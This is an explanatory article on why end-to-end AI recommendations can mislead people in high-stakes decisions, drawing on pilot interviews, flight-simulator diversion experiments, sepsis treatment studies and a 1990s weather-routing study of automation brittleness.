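# The limits of end-to-end AI recommendations in high-stakes decisions

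## What an end-to-end recommendation is

An AI decision aid is an artificial intelligence system that helps a person make a decision. Researchers and companies have developed them for physicians, lenders, recruiters and police forces, among others. In these fields, a person usually makes the final decision and is responsible for the result. The common hope is that people and machines will make up for each other's weaknesses, since a machine can process far more data while a person better understands context and values.

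An end-to-end recommendation is a proposed final decision that an AI computes directly from the input data, without involving the person who must decide. Many of these aids show the person such a recommendation to accept or reject. A typical example is a likely diagnosis computed directly from a patient's record. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, calls an aid recommendation-centric when its main function is to give these recommendations. His alternative is process-oriented support, which helps with the steps leading to a decision and makes a recommendation optional.

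Research on AI decision aids focuses mainly on systems that recommend a decision. In *Beyond Recommendations*, a flight-simulator study that forms part of Zhang's thesis, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) attribute this more to technical convenience than to any study of what people need. Modern machine learning makes it easy to treat a decision as a prediction problem, with the case as input and the decision as output. Because the AI will sometimes be wrong, this arrangement depends on the person's ability to recognise a bad recommendation.

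### Alerts, displays and full automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages of a task, each of which can be automated to a different extent: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system that makes an end-to-end recommendation does the first three in one go, then waits for a person's approval.

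Flight diversions illustrate these boundaries. When a medical emergency, a technical failure or bad weather prevents a flight from reaching its planned destination, the pilots must choose another airport. Zhang and colleagues built four versions of a computer aid for this decision. The simplest had no AI and listed the surrounding airports in a table, with runway, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. It automated little beyond gathering information. Another version coloured entries yellow or red to mark possible problems, such as a wet runway. This version did some analysis but did not recommend an airport.

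The version with recommendations sorted the table by the AI's evaluation, and selected and marked up to three airports to consider. The pilots could edit the criteria behind this selection, which gave them more influence over the result than a bare answer would have. The fourth version combined the coloured hints during normal flight with recommendations in an emergency. None of the four was full automation, in which the system would also carry out its choice and turn the aircraft towards the new airport without anyone's consent.

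Alerts are harder to classify because they differ in how much of the decision the software has already made. An alert usually draws attention to a condition and leaves the response open. For example, when an alert shows that a storm has moved onto the route, the crew must still work out what to do. Zhang and colleagues mention a hospital tool that computes each patient's risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. If the physician is trying to determine whether a patient is developing sepsis, the alert already provides the answer, so it works as an end-to-end recommendation however it is labeled.

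### A diversion, step by step

Airlines train pilots to make decisions like this in a fixed order. The best-known scheme in Germany, also common elsewhere in Europe, is FOR-DEC. *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a working group that Lufthansa set up in autumn 1992 with psychologists from the German Aerospace Center. The group wanted a memory aid for the cockpit and attached a question to each step. The right-hand column below matches each step to the nearest of the four stages of automation, though the fit is only approximate.

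| Step | Question for the crew | Nearest stage of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What's the matter? | Acquiring information |
| Options | What kind of possibilities do we have? | Analysing information |
| Risks and benefits | What pleads for what? | Analysing information |
| Decision | What are we going to do? | Selecting a decision |
| Execution | Who does what, when, and how? | Carrying it out |
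| Check | Is everything still ok? | Acquiring information again |

The hyphen in the middle marks a pause before the decision, in which the crew asks whether anything essential is missing. There are other schemes, such as DECIDE and 3P, and Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation regards them all as descriptions of essentially the same cycle.

Soll and colleagues open with a flight on which the steps went badly. On 12 July 2000 the crew of Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, bound from Crete to Hanover, found after take-off that the landing gear would not retract. Flying with the gear down raised fuel consumption drastically. The crew could have returned to Crete, which they did not discuss, or landed at one of several airports along the route. They settled on Vienna. The copilot's later calculations showed less fuel than the crew had first reckoned with. The check is meant to catch this kind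 of change, but they stuck to Vienna. The engines stopped for lack of fuel, and the captain glided the aircraft to the ground about 600 metres short of the runway. The aircraft was wrecked or nearly so, and a few people had minor injuries. Austrian investigators listed the crew's failure to develop alternative strategies among the causes.

Suppose an aid had proposed Vienna at the start, using consumption figures for an aircraft with its gear up. The proposal would have entered this sequence at the fourth step, the decision. Such software handles something like the facts, options and risks internally, so the crew would not have seen the one fact that ruled Vienna out. To find the flaw, they would have had to work back from Vienna to the fuel figures (backward reasoning), although they are trained to work from the facts towards an airport (forward reasoning). A warning that the fuel would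 not last to Vienna would have entered at the facts, or later at the check, and left the choice of airport to them.

FOR-DEC describes how pilots should decide, but even without an AI they don't always decide that way. When Soll and colleagues questioned 14 experienced pilots, all of them had used the scheme successfully, and 11 valued it for complex situations or decisions that needed structure. Eight thought it rather counterproductive when time is short or the only solution is obvious. One argued that with a fire on board, the crew should simply land at the nearest possible airport. Experienced pilots had also told the researchers that crews sometimes use FOR-DEC to justify a decision, and that they often skip the check because they feel an urge to act. The sample was small and came through the researchers' own contacts. The researchers also noted that nobody had yet evaluated how useful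 decision schemes like this are in real flight. A recommendation that goes straight to the decision bypasses the earlier steps, but how much the crew loses depends on how well they would have taken those steps themselves.

### Accepted or rejected, right or wrong

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the person can accept or reject it. Researchers base their main terms on these four combinations.

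| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The scheme is popular because it is easy to apply. An experimenter who knows the right answers only has to record whether people accepted each recommendation when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

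The table works best when there are only two possible answers, because rejecting the wrong one then yields the right one. A crew with many airports in range can reject a bad proposal and still pick another bad airport. The table also doesn't show what the person would have done without the aid. If a crew had already chosen an unsuitable airport before the software proposed the same one, their acceptance counts as overreliance, even though the software didn't change their choice.

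Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, show them the recommendation and then ask again. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right, and they check whether the person's final answer was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018. Ten used the simple table, ten used this stricter count, and two asked whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. However, asking people to answer before they see a recommendation is also a known way to reduce overreliance, so the stricter method changes the behaviour it is meant to measure.

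A deeper objection is to grading reliance by outcome at all. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) call this usual approach outcome-graded reliance and propose strategy-graded reliance as an alternative. Under strategy grading, relying on the AI is appropriate if one should expect the AI to do better than the person on the decision in question, however that decision turns out. Zhang shows why this is needed with an example of two loan applicants who have identical profiles and receive identical recommendations, but one repays and the other defaults. If a loan officer accepts both recommendations, outcome grading counts one acceptance as appropriate and the other as an error, even though the officer did the same thing in both cases.

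Suppose an aid proposes a suitable airport in 95 of 100 diversions, crews deciding alone find one in 80, and nothing in the cockpit reveals which five proposals are bad. A crew that always accepts will do better than one that always decides alone. Graded by outcome, five of its acceptances still count as overreliance, but graded by strategy, none of the hundred is a mistake. Accepting stops being the best strategy when the crew has relevant information that the aid lacks. For example, if the crew hears over the radio that the proposed airport is congested, and knows that the aid has no traffic data, it should expect its own judgement to be better in this case. Accepting would then be a poor strategy even if the traffic cleared before the crew arrived.

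Strategy grading seems the fairer way to judge a person, but it is much harder to use because an experimenter must know how well the AI and the person could each be expected to do on the particular case, which is often unclear. Zhang therefore graded by outcomes in his own experiments, and reduced the resulting unfairness by choosing tasks with a definite right answer. A rate of overreliance measured this way shows how often people ended up with bad advice, but not whether they were unwise to take it.

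### High stakes and the two ways an error can end

Zhang treats a decision as high-stakes when a bad choice can have severe consequences. Severity is central, but two other features also matter for the design of a decision aid. The first is how easily the decision can be changed. The crew of flight 3378 could have revised their plan while suitable airports were within reach, but each airport became harder to return to once they had passed it, and they could not recover the fuel they had burned. The second is that a particular person is accountable for the result. Pilots are responsible for diversions and have to account for their choice, so they need reasons for it as well as a recommendation.

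A decision can be high-stakes without being difficult. A fire on board, for example, may leave only one sensible course, so the choice is easy even though lives depend on it. A task can also be hard and matter very little. Many experiments on reliance use tasks with little at stake for the participants, such as judging whether a short text expresses a positive or negative opinion. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers.

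The consequences of a wrong recommendation depend heavily on whether the person notices the error. A crew that notices will reject the proposed airport, but they will have spent time checking it and must still make their own decision, perhaps from the beginning and with less fuel than when the proposal appeared. In the two-by-two table, this counts as appropriate reliance, a success, however long it took. A crew that does not notice will accept the proposal, possibly sooner than they would have reached their own decision, and set course for the wrong airport.

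## Why a finished answer is hard to work with

Whether a crew notices a bad proposal depends partly on how well they can work with it. Zhang argues that people often struggle with end-to-end recommendations because the system leaves them out until the answer is complete. The argument, parts of which other researchers share, has four premises:

- The person took no part in producing the answer.
- To judge the answer, they must reconstruct the case for it, which is a second task on top of the decision.
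- They do this by working from the answer back to the facts, which narrows what they look for.
- They often know things that the system doesn't, and a closed answer gives them nowhere to add them.

If all of this is true, the aid takes attention away from the decision it should be helping with.

### A second task on top of the decision

An end-to-end recommendation, almost by definition, gives a person an answer they had no part in producing. This matters because people learn things while making a decision. A crew that has compared six airports knows why it rejected five of them. If it rejected one because of fog and the fog then lifts, the crew can see at once that this airport is an option again. A crew that has only received the name of the sixth airport has to gain this knowledge before it can judge the recommendation.

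Zhang calls this review a secondary task. To review a recommended airport, the crew would have to find out which criteria counted in its favour, whether the figures behind them are current, and whether another airport would be better. Answering the last question properly is about as much work as choosing an airport without any aid. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, add that more complex decisions take more effort to review. They expect the problem to grow as generative AI becomes able to produce complete solutions to harder tasks.

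The same complaint comes up in medicine, where Burgess, Jankovic and colleagues (2023) described checking a recommendation as a "research task" in *Healthcare AI Treatment Decision Support*. Zhang applies the phrase to complex decisions in general, and thinks people are unlikely to accept the extra work when their jobs are already demanding. A physician who receives an unexpected treatment proposal might have to look up the evidence for it, review the patient's history and consider alternatives within the same appointment.

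Designers usually respond by adding an explanation. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend" and objects that the explanations mostly describe how the AI reached its decision and do little to help people reach their own. If so, the explanation gives people one more thing to review.

### From the answer back to the facts

Reviewing a recommendation means reasoning backward from a proposed decision to the facts, instead of forward from the facts to a decision. In *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), an interview study by Zhang, Storath and colleagues, an airline pilot described a diversion that illustrates the difference. He had been flying to Hamburg, with Hanover as the planned alternative, and had to land somewhere else.

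The pilot reasoned forward from the fact that other flights to Hamburg were in the same position as his. Many of them might also go to Hanover, and controllers could then make him circle there until he was down to his minimum fuel and had no other airport left to choose. He landed at an airport along the route instead.

If a decision aid had proposed Hanover, the crew would have reasoned backward from it, checking the runway, the weather, the flying time and the fuel remaining on arrival. Hanover could have passed all four checks, and none of them would have led the crew to ask where the other Hamburg flights were going, because that question comes from thinking about the situation rather than about Hanover.

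A careful crew might still have thought of the traffic. The premise is about what people tend to look for, so it needs evidence. Some evidence comes from the simulator, where Zhang and colleagues found that pilots chose a congested airport more often when the aid recommended it. Zhang and Reicherts report a similar pattern in a study in which people picked exchange-traded funds to suit a given investor. One tool, built on a language model, recommended a set of funds with short reasons. The other asked participants for their own plan first and then commented on it.

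With the recommendations, participants tended to review each suggestion separately and had less sense of how it would affect the whole portfolio. They made more trades and ended up slightly less diversified. We would expect this if backward reasoning narrows the search, since people can't judge a portfolio's diversification by checking a single fund. However, the other tool also made participants write out their reasoning, which some found useful in itself, so the order of reasoning may not explain the entire difference.

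### Knowledge that the system lacks

The pilot of the Hamburg flight gave another example of what a crew may need to know. If the landing gear will not come down, he would want a carpet of foam on the runway. He would need to know whether the local fire brigade could lay one, and whether it could put out a fire on an aircraft with 180 people on board and get them out. He found it hard to believe that any system would cover everything of this kind. Koon argues more generally that AI systems largely cannot encode the human factors and complexities that people take into account.

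A finished answer makes this gap hard to deal with. A crew that knows the fire brigade at the proposed airport is too small can reject the airport, but it can't correct that one item and keep the rest of the system's evaluation. How serious this is depends on the design. The simulator aid with editable criteria let pilots change some inputs, but only for factors its designers had included.

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller argued more broadly, in Zhang and colleagues' summary, that decision support built around recommendations does not fit how people think when they make decisions, and that recommendations take control away from them. A person can still refuse a recommendation, but only after the software has chosen which option they will examine first and which evidence counted. Miller would rather have the software present evidence for and against the options the person is considering.

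### What eight pilots said

The 2023 interviews tested some of these ideas on people who make diversion decisions. The eight pilots averaged about 10,300 flying hours. Seven flew for German airlines, and the eighth was a former fighter pilot who test-flies passenger aircraft. Sessions lasted about two hours. The pilots first described a difficult diversion, or a simulator exercise if they had never had one. The researchers then demonstrated two prototypes, using the case of a passenger with a heart attack.

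The first prototype, Global Suggestions, had pilots set criteria, such as flying time or distance to a hospital, and rank them by importance. It then ranked the airports and highlighted the best ones. The second, Local Hints, attached warnings to individual entries in a table, for example about a storm on the route, during both normal flight and emergencies. It did not rank the airports. Both were mock-ups that the pilots watched over a video call and could not try.

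The researchers also asked what the pilots would do if the system missed something important, such as a no-fly zone that made the best-looking airport unavailable. The pilots were sceptical of having to look out for such gaps. Seven of the eight said they would only use a system they could rely on, and they did not want to wonder mid-decision whether it was correct. One said he or she wouldn't use it at all in that case: "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself."

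Yet the pilots did not intend to trust the system blindly. Five mentioned the danger of relying on it too much, six said they would double-check it, and five said they would make their own decision before consulting it. These plans seem to contradict their refusal to question the system.

Zhang and colleagues resolve this with researcher Alan Dix's idea of appropriation, which means using a tool for one's own purpose of the moment, including purposes its designers did not foresee. On this reading, the pilots objected to inspecting the system's answers but were happy to use its output in their own reasoning, which already involves a good deal of checking. One pilot wanted to use the system as a mirror for what the crew had already thought about. A pilot who does this is checking whether the plan still looks sound, and goes back to the plan if the system disagrees, without having to carry out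 a separate review.

This also helps explain the features the pilots asked for. Five wanted to hide airports they had ruled out. They were interested in the reasons behind an evaluation, but none asked how the system would work internally. Five liked being able to plan ahead during normal flight. One pilot estimated having had four or five diversions in twelve years, so a tool that appeared only in emergencies would still be unfamiliar when it was needed.

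I find no direct test of appropriation in these interviews, only an interpretation that fits what the pilots said.

Appropriation also doesn't remove the need for trust. A pilot who acts on a storm warning still depends on it being right, which may be why one pilot wanted to know how old the data were and another wanted a link to the source. But a single warning is easier to check against a weather report than a complete ranking is, so it requires less trust.

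The pilots' preferences also complicate the argument. Five of the eight preferred Global Suggestions, the prototype that made recommendations, and only two preferred Local Hints. The researchers attribute this mostly to the tidier display and the ranking, which seven pilots liked. Four said they had not noticed much difference in what the two prototypes did, and five would have liked a combination.

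### Clinicians with a language model

People can also skip the review. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with language-model tools. The first seven could use the tools as they liked. The clinicians readily described the case in detail, but then skimmed the output for a single cue that confirmed what they were looking for, and moved on.

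The other five clinicians received more guidance and engaged more deeply with the output. For some tasks, they first wrote a note to a specialist, as they might in ordinary practice, and then used it as their prompt. With groups this small, variation between individuals may explain some of the difference, and the researchers did find that engagement varied with cognitive style. Still, the skimming suggests that the second premise needs a qualification: people must reconstruct the case for an answer to judge it properly, but they may do much less than that.

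Working with a model can take extra time even when the model helps. Rahdari and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 92 practising physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients. Physicians who used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, alongside their usual resources scored higher than those who used only their usual resources, but spent longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. The extra time may have gone into reviewing its output or thinking harder about the patient.

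### Where the premises are weaker

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If only one airport within range is open, a crew can confirm this quickly, however long the search would have taken. So people can sometimes judge an answer without reconstructing the case for it. Easy checking helps most when any acceptable answer will do, as with a fire on board. Confirming that an airport is the best of twenty still requires comparing it with the others.

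The contrast between forward and backward reasoning is also less sharp in practice than in training. The interviewed pilots said that when time is short, they mostly just check whether the first available option is feasible. This fits the recognition-primed decision model, a well-known account of expert judgement in which experts think of one option that suits the situation, imagine how it would play out, and look for another only if they find a problem. They also reason from an option back to the facts, but the option came from their own reading of the situation, so it already reflects some of what they know. The premise that a recommendation narrows the search is therefore weaker, at least for urgent decisions, where the search would have been narrow anyway.

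Experts sometimes want only a second opinion. If they have already reached a decision, they have their own reasons for it, so it matters less that they took no part in producing the AI's answer. An answer that agrees with theirs adds little work. In the simulator, recommendations did speed up one decision when pilots had received hints beforehand. But if the two answers differ, the expert has to review the recommendation when they thought they had finished.

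A recommendation can also bring up an option that the person missed. One of the pilots looked forward to moments of "ah, I didn't think of that!", as with a good co-pilot. In the investment study, participants found that the tool with recommendations gave them more new ideas, and were evenly split over which tool they preferred. The crew of flight 3378 never discussed returning to Crete, so a recommendation to return would have given them another option to consider. The premise that recommendations narrow people's search therefore applies mainly to those who would otherwise have searched more widely.

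People do not always accept or reject an AI's answer whole, which is a problem for the premise that a finished answer leaves no room for their own knowledge. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of treatment recommendations for sepsis, found that clinicians often gave the AI credence but rarely followed its recommendation completely.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes improve decisions. They asked 228 critical care physicians in the United States to choose fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in up to six difficult written cases. Each physician saw a single form of AI advice in all but one case. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

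| Advice shown | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those shown options to avoid, although none of the three aided groups differed significantly from unaided physicians. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who moved one step away from it, for example to a slightly different amount of fluid, made far better choices than those who moved further. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and most of them had received the single recommendation.

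With the recommendation, physicians also chose exactly the treatment it named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without the AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The result does not carry over easily to diversions, because a physician can adjust a dose by one step, whereas a crew with doubts about Hanover must either land there or choose another airport. All three forms of advice in the experiment were finished answers, in which the AI judged treatments directly from patient data. The experiment did not include an aid that helped physicians gather or interpret the facts.

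## Experiments in which pilots were given recommendations

When a flight has to divert, software can help the crew gather and interpret facts about the surrounding airports without proposing one of them. This allows the comparison that the sepsis experiment left out. Zhang and colleagues ran it in a flight simulator with 32 professional pilots (30 first officers and two captains) from four German airlines. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flying hours, but only 1.5 diversions.

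Each pilot used one of the four versions of the aid described earlier, with eight pilots per version. One group had recommendations, one had the coloured hints, one had hints followed by recommendations in the emergency, and one had only the plain table, without AI.

Each pilot sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320 with the aid on a tablet beside them. The pilots worked through the same three emergencies in the same order, thinking aloud, and announced which airport they would divert to, but did not have to fly there. The researchers encouraged them to consider everything they would on a real flight, including calls to their company or to air traffic control. They also told the pilots that the AI took into account only what was in the table.

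### Three emergencies

Most diversions have no single right answer, so before the experiment the researchers discussed the scenarios with four other pilots to learn what pilots would choose and why.

The first emergency was an engine failure during the climb out of Geneva, on a flight to London. The aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. The researchers wanted pilots to agree with this recommendation so that they would start out trusting the system, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose that airport.

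In the second, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the aid recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected resistance because the four pilots they had consulted would rather have stayed in Europe, but 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Seven of the eight pilots without AI chose it too, so the recommendation seems to have made no difference.

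The third emergency recreated the Hamburg flight from the earlier interviews. About an hour before landing, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed Hamburg. The aid recommended Hanover because it did not account for the other flights diverting there. The researchers made this flawed recommendation more tempting by giving Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig slightly worse weather, though still good enough to land in. If a pilot asked what the airline wanted, the researchers said it would prefer Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

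Pilots who brought up traffic, or wanted to ask air traffic control about it, learned that Hanover was already running out of capacity. Anyone who chose Hanover had therefore not considered traffic, and the researchers counted this as overreliance.

### Who chose Hanover

| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
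| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots without AI. The 95% confidence interval for this relative risk is 0.92 to 39.18, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small groups, gave p = 0.02. If the recommendations had no effect, an increase at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

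That p-value slightly overstates the evidence. Zhang and colleagues used a one-sided test because they assumed that adding AI would increase overreliance, and a two-sided test gives 0.04. They also compared each of the three AI versions with the plain table. The simplest correction for three comparisons, multiplying each p-value by three, would raise the one-sided figure to 0.06. The recommendations probably led some pilots to choose Hanover, but eight pilots per group are too few to show how strong the effect is.

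The other two versions had smaller increases over the plain table, and neither was statistically significant. The relative risk was 4 with hints (p = 0.14) and 3 with both (p = 0.28).

The experiment does not establish that recommendations mislead pilots more than hints do. The same one-sided test on 6 of 8 against 4 of 8 gives a p-value of about 0.30, and there would have been no gap if two pilots had decided differently.

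Seven pilots without AI avoided Hanover, but the last column of the table shows that only five of them did so because of traffic. The other two favoured Berlin because it was closer and hardly discussed Hanover, so they avoided it without noticing the traffic problem. The pilots without AI saw airports listed by flying time, whereas the version with recommendations put Hanover at the top. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the order of the list rather than from pilots thinking less carefully. If we count only the pilots who avoided Hanover because of traffic, there were 5 of 8 without AI and 2 of 8 with recommendations, a difference that could more easily be chance (p = 0.16).

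### How pilots ended up there

In the Hamburg scenario, all eight pilots who were given recommendations considered airports they had found in other ways, such as by asking about the company's preferences or looking for familiar names. Five of the eight also considered the recommended airports, and all five chose Hanover. The two who thought of the traffic were among the three who disregarded the recommendations.

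Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots need to reason forward to think of things the system leaves out. The pattern fits that explanation, but pilots who ignore a recommendation may also be more thorough to begin with, and three pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The hints could also distract pilots. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with braking conditions described as "medium to good", which the system marked in red. Pilots with the plain table either said briefly that this wasn't critical or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, even though they also considered the runway safe. One said it had made her look at Hanover, although she knew the braking was fine.

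The version without recommendations also nudged pilots towards Hanover, because someone had to decide which values to mark in red. A better threshold might have lowered the figure of 4 in 8, but the researchers did not test one.

The aid also differed from most current AI in that it did not use machine learning. It used a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. The formula scored each airport on each criterion, penalised a missed criterion more heavily than it rewarded an exceeded one, and added up the weighted results. The researchers argue that, with so many criteria, it was still hard to see why a particular airport ranked first. That is plausible for a pilot in a hurry, but the makers of such a formula know which factors they left out and can tell the pilots, as they did here. This may be much harder with a learned model, so pilots might have more trouble guessing where it will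 go wrong.

However, the participants worked alone, whereas airliners normally have two pilots. The four pilots the researchers consulted beforehand discussed the scenario together and brought up the traffic in Hanover without prompting. A second pilot in the simulator might have mentioned it too.

### Why recommendations alone saved no time over hints

The researchers had predicted that hints would reduce overreliance but take pilots longer to use than a finished answer. They measured the time from when a pilot called up the aid, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced a decision.

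After the engine failure, pilots decided 85 seconds sooner on average with recommendations than with the plain table (p = 0.066), 99 seconds sooner with hints (p = 0.025) and 119 seconds sooner with both (p = 0.006). The differences among the three AI versions were not significant. The Hamburg scenario had no time pressure, and decision times hardly depended on the version (p = 0.66).

In the medical emergency, pilots with recommendations alone or hints alone decided about as fast as those with the plain table, since most only checked the nearest airport, which they could do quickly without AI. But pilots with both recommendations and hints decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). The confidence interval runs from about 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. The difference is significant at the study's threshold of 0.1, but not at the more common 0.05.

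The researchers think these pilots had already prepared a plan. While the flight was still normal, the hints helped them work out that they should go to Casablanca if something urgent happened. When the passenger fell ill and the system recommended Casablanca, this confirmed their plan. Six of the eight pilots with both features used the recommendation as confirmation, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations alone. The others with recommendations alone more often started from the recommended airport and then had to check it.

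This would also explain why the advantage was weaker elsewhere. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reorient themselves. In the Hamburg scenario, they needed an airport that was convenient for the passengers, but they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, so their plans would have helped less.

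The measured times exclude time spent preparing. This is reasonable because pilots try to keep a fallback airport in mind during normal flight anyway, and a minute matters far more in an emergency. But participants in a simulator study have good reason to expect trouble, and these scenarios began only a couple of minutes before the incident. Pilots may prepare less diligently in the fifth hour of an uneventful night flight.

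### What the pilots thought of the aid

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the system's most useful feature was its quick overview of information that they now have to collect from several sources. The version without AI also provided this overview, but six pilots found the amount of information overwhelming, and many valued the AI for pointing out what was relevant.

Seventeen pilots found the recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot disliked how quickly a crew might go along with the system: "ah okay, if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". All the pilots accepted the hints, though seven insisted that the colours had to make sense.

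A captain compared the problem to working with a first officer. If he says which airport he favours, the first officer will probably agree, and the crew loses a chance to catch any mistake he has made, so he tries to let the first officer speak first. Several participants suggested that the system should likewise withhold its recommendation until they had reached a decision.

Four pilots thought the AI could draw attention to good airports that a crew doesn't know well, and that it doesn't overlook things under time pressure. This comparison doesn't account for that advantage.

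Pilots had more questions about what the system covered than about how it worked. Seventeen asked questions such as whether the flying time included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why the system recommended a particular airport. This priority is sensible. The weakness of the Hanover recommendation was traffic, which the system did not cover, so an explanation of how it had weighed the runway and the weather would not have revealed the problem.

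Some pilots edited the criteria when their favourite airport was not among the recommendations. If that got it onto the list, they took it as confirmation of their choice. This is weak evidence, because they had loosened the criteria until the airport passed. One pilot tried this and failed, which was probably more useful because it led him to reconsider his decision.

### A planner that treated forecasts as certain

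Hanover illustrates what engineers call brittleness, when a system performs well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails in others. Three decades earlier, researchers were studying how brittleness affects pilots. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested a computer tool for rerouting aircraft around bad weather. They published a further paper on brittleness in 1997.

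Thirty airline pilots took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They worked in three groups of ten, and each group had more automation than the last:

- The first group sketched routes on a map, and the computer filled in details such as fuel, arrival time and altitude.
- The second could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
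- The third had both of these tools, but the computer also proposed a route of its own at the start.

All thirty pilots worked through the same four flights across the United States. For each flight, the table shows how many pilots in each group made the choice on which the groups differed most.

| Flight | Choice | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Computer's route, close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
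| Oakland to Joliet | Slower route to the south | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor route to the east | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Computer's route to the north | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The flight to San Antonio was the test of brittleness. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain. Its automatic proposal had to avoid all predicted turbulence and precipitation, so it went east, between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer found a much more sensible route to the west.

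Four of the ten pilots who saw the automatic proposal took the eastern route. In the debriefing, these pilots themselves concluded that it was a very poor choice (Smith and McCoy, 1991, *Enroute Flight Planning*). Three pilots in the middle group and one of those who could only sketch also took the eastern route.

Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, stress that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but in their sample this was four pilots instead of one. They report no significance test for these counts, and a one-sided Fisher test gives p = 0.15. The middle group's results are also hard to interpret, because the computer's suggestion depended on the limits each pilot set. Pilots who started by allowing light turbulence and precipitation got the western route straight away.

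### Checking against the same forecast

Blind trust can't explain why pilots accepted the poor route. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic proposal worked out alternatives in a different direction, compared with five of those who could only sketch and three in the middle group.

Several of the pilots created the western route for comparison, then rejected it solely because the predicted turbulence was moderate at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. Since they saw no other plausible option, they went back to the computer's proposal. They showed no sign of having considered how the storms around that route might develop.

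This check could hardly have exposed the flaw. The computer had chosen the eastern route because the forecast showed no turbulence along it, so a pilot who consulted the same forecast would find nothing wrong. The display showed an obvious problem with the western route, but it did not show the eastern route's danger, which was that the display might be wrong. The pilots knew that forecasts are uncertain but did not apply this knowledge when they needed it.

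On the flight from Portland, by contrast, the way pilots worked did make them think about uncertainty. Those who had to sketch their own route built it one leg at a time, and at one point they had to choose the next leg on a magnified map that showed how close the direct path came to the storm. Six of the ten went further north to leave more room in case the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots viewed the computer's route on a map of the whole country, where it looked fine. Layton and colleagues say they had not foreseen this effect either. All the routes were reasonable in this case, so the extra caution was not clearly better, but it shows that a task can prompt people to think about uncertainty without being told to.

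For this reason, the researchers consider "overreliance" a shallow label. It means that a pilot accepted something wrong, but it doesn't identify which step of the pilot's reasoning failed, which a designer needs to know.

### Pilots without recommendations also made mistakes

The sketching group did not always plan well. On the flight from Oakland, four of its ten members went south around a storm and into headwinds. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern route, which the computer would have found. Three pilots in the group had never opened the wind map.

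These pilots had more trouble with the flight to San Antonio. One pilot sketched a route around the entire eastern side of the storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. Another reasoned forward but still arrived at the same poor eastern route that the computer had proposed to others. At each waypoint he considered only where to go next, and he never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one.

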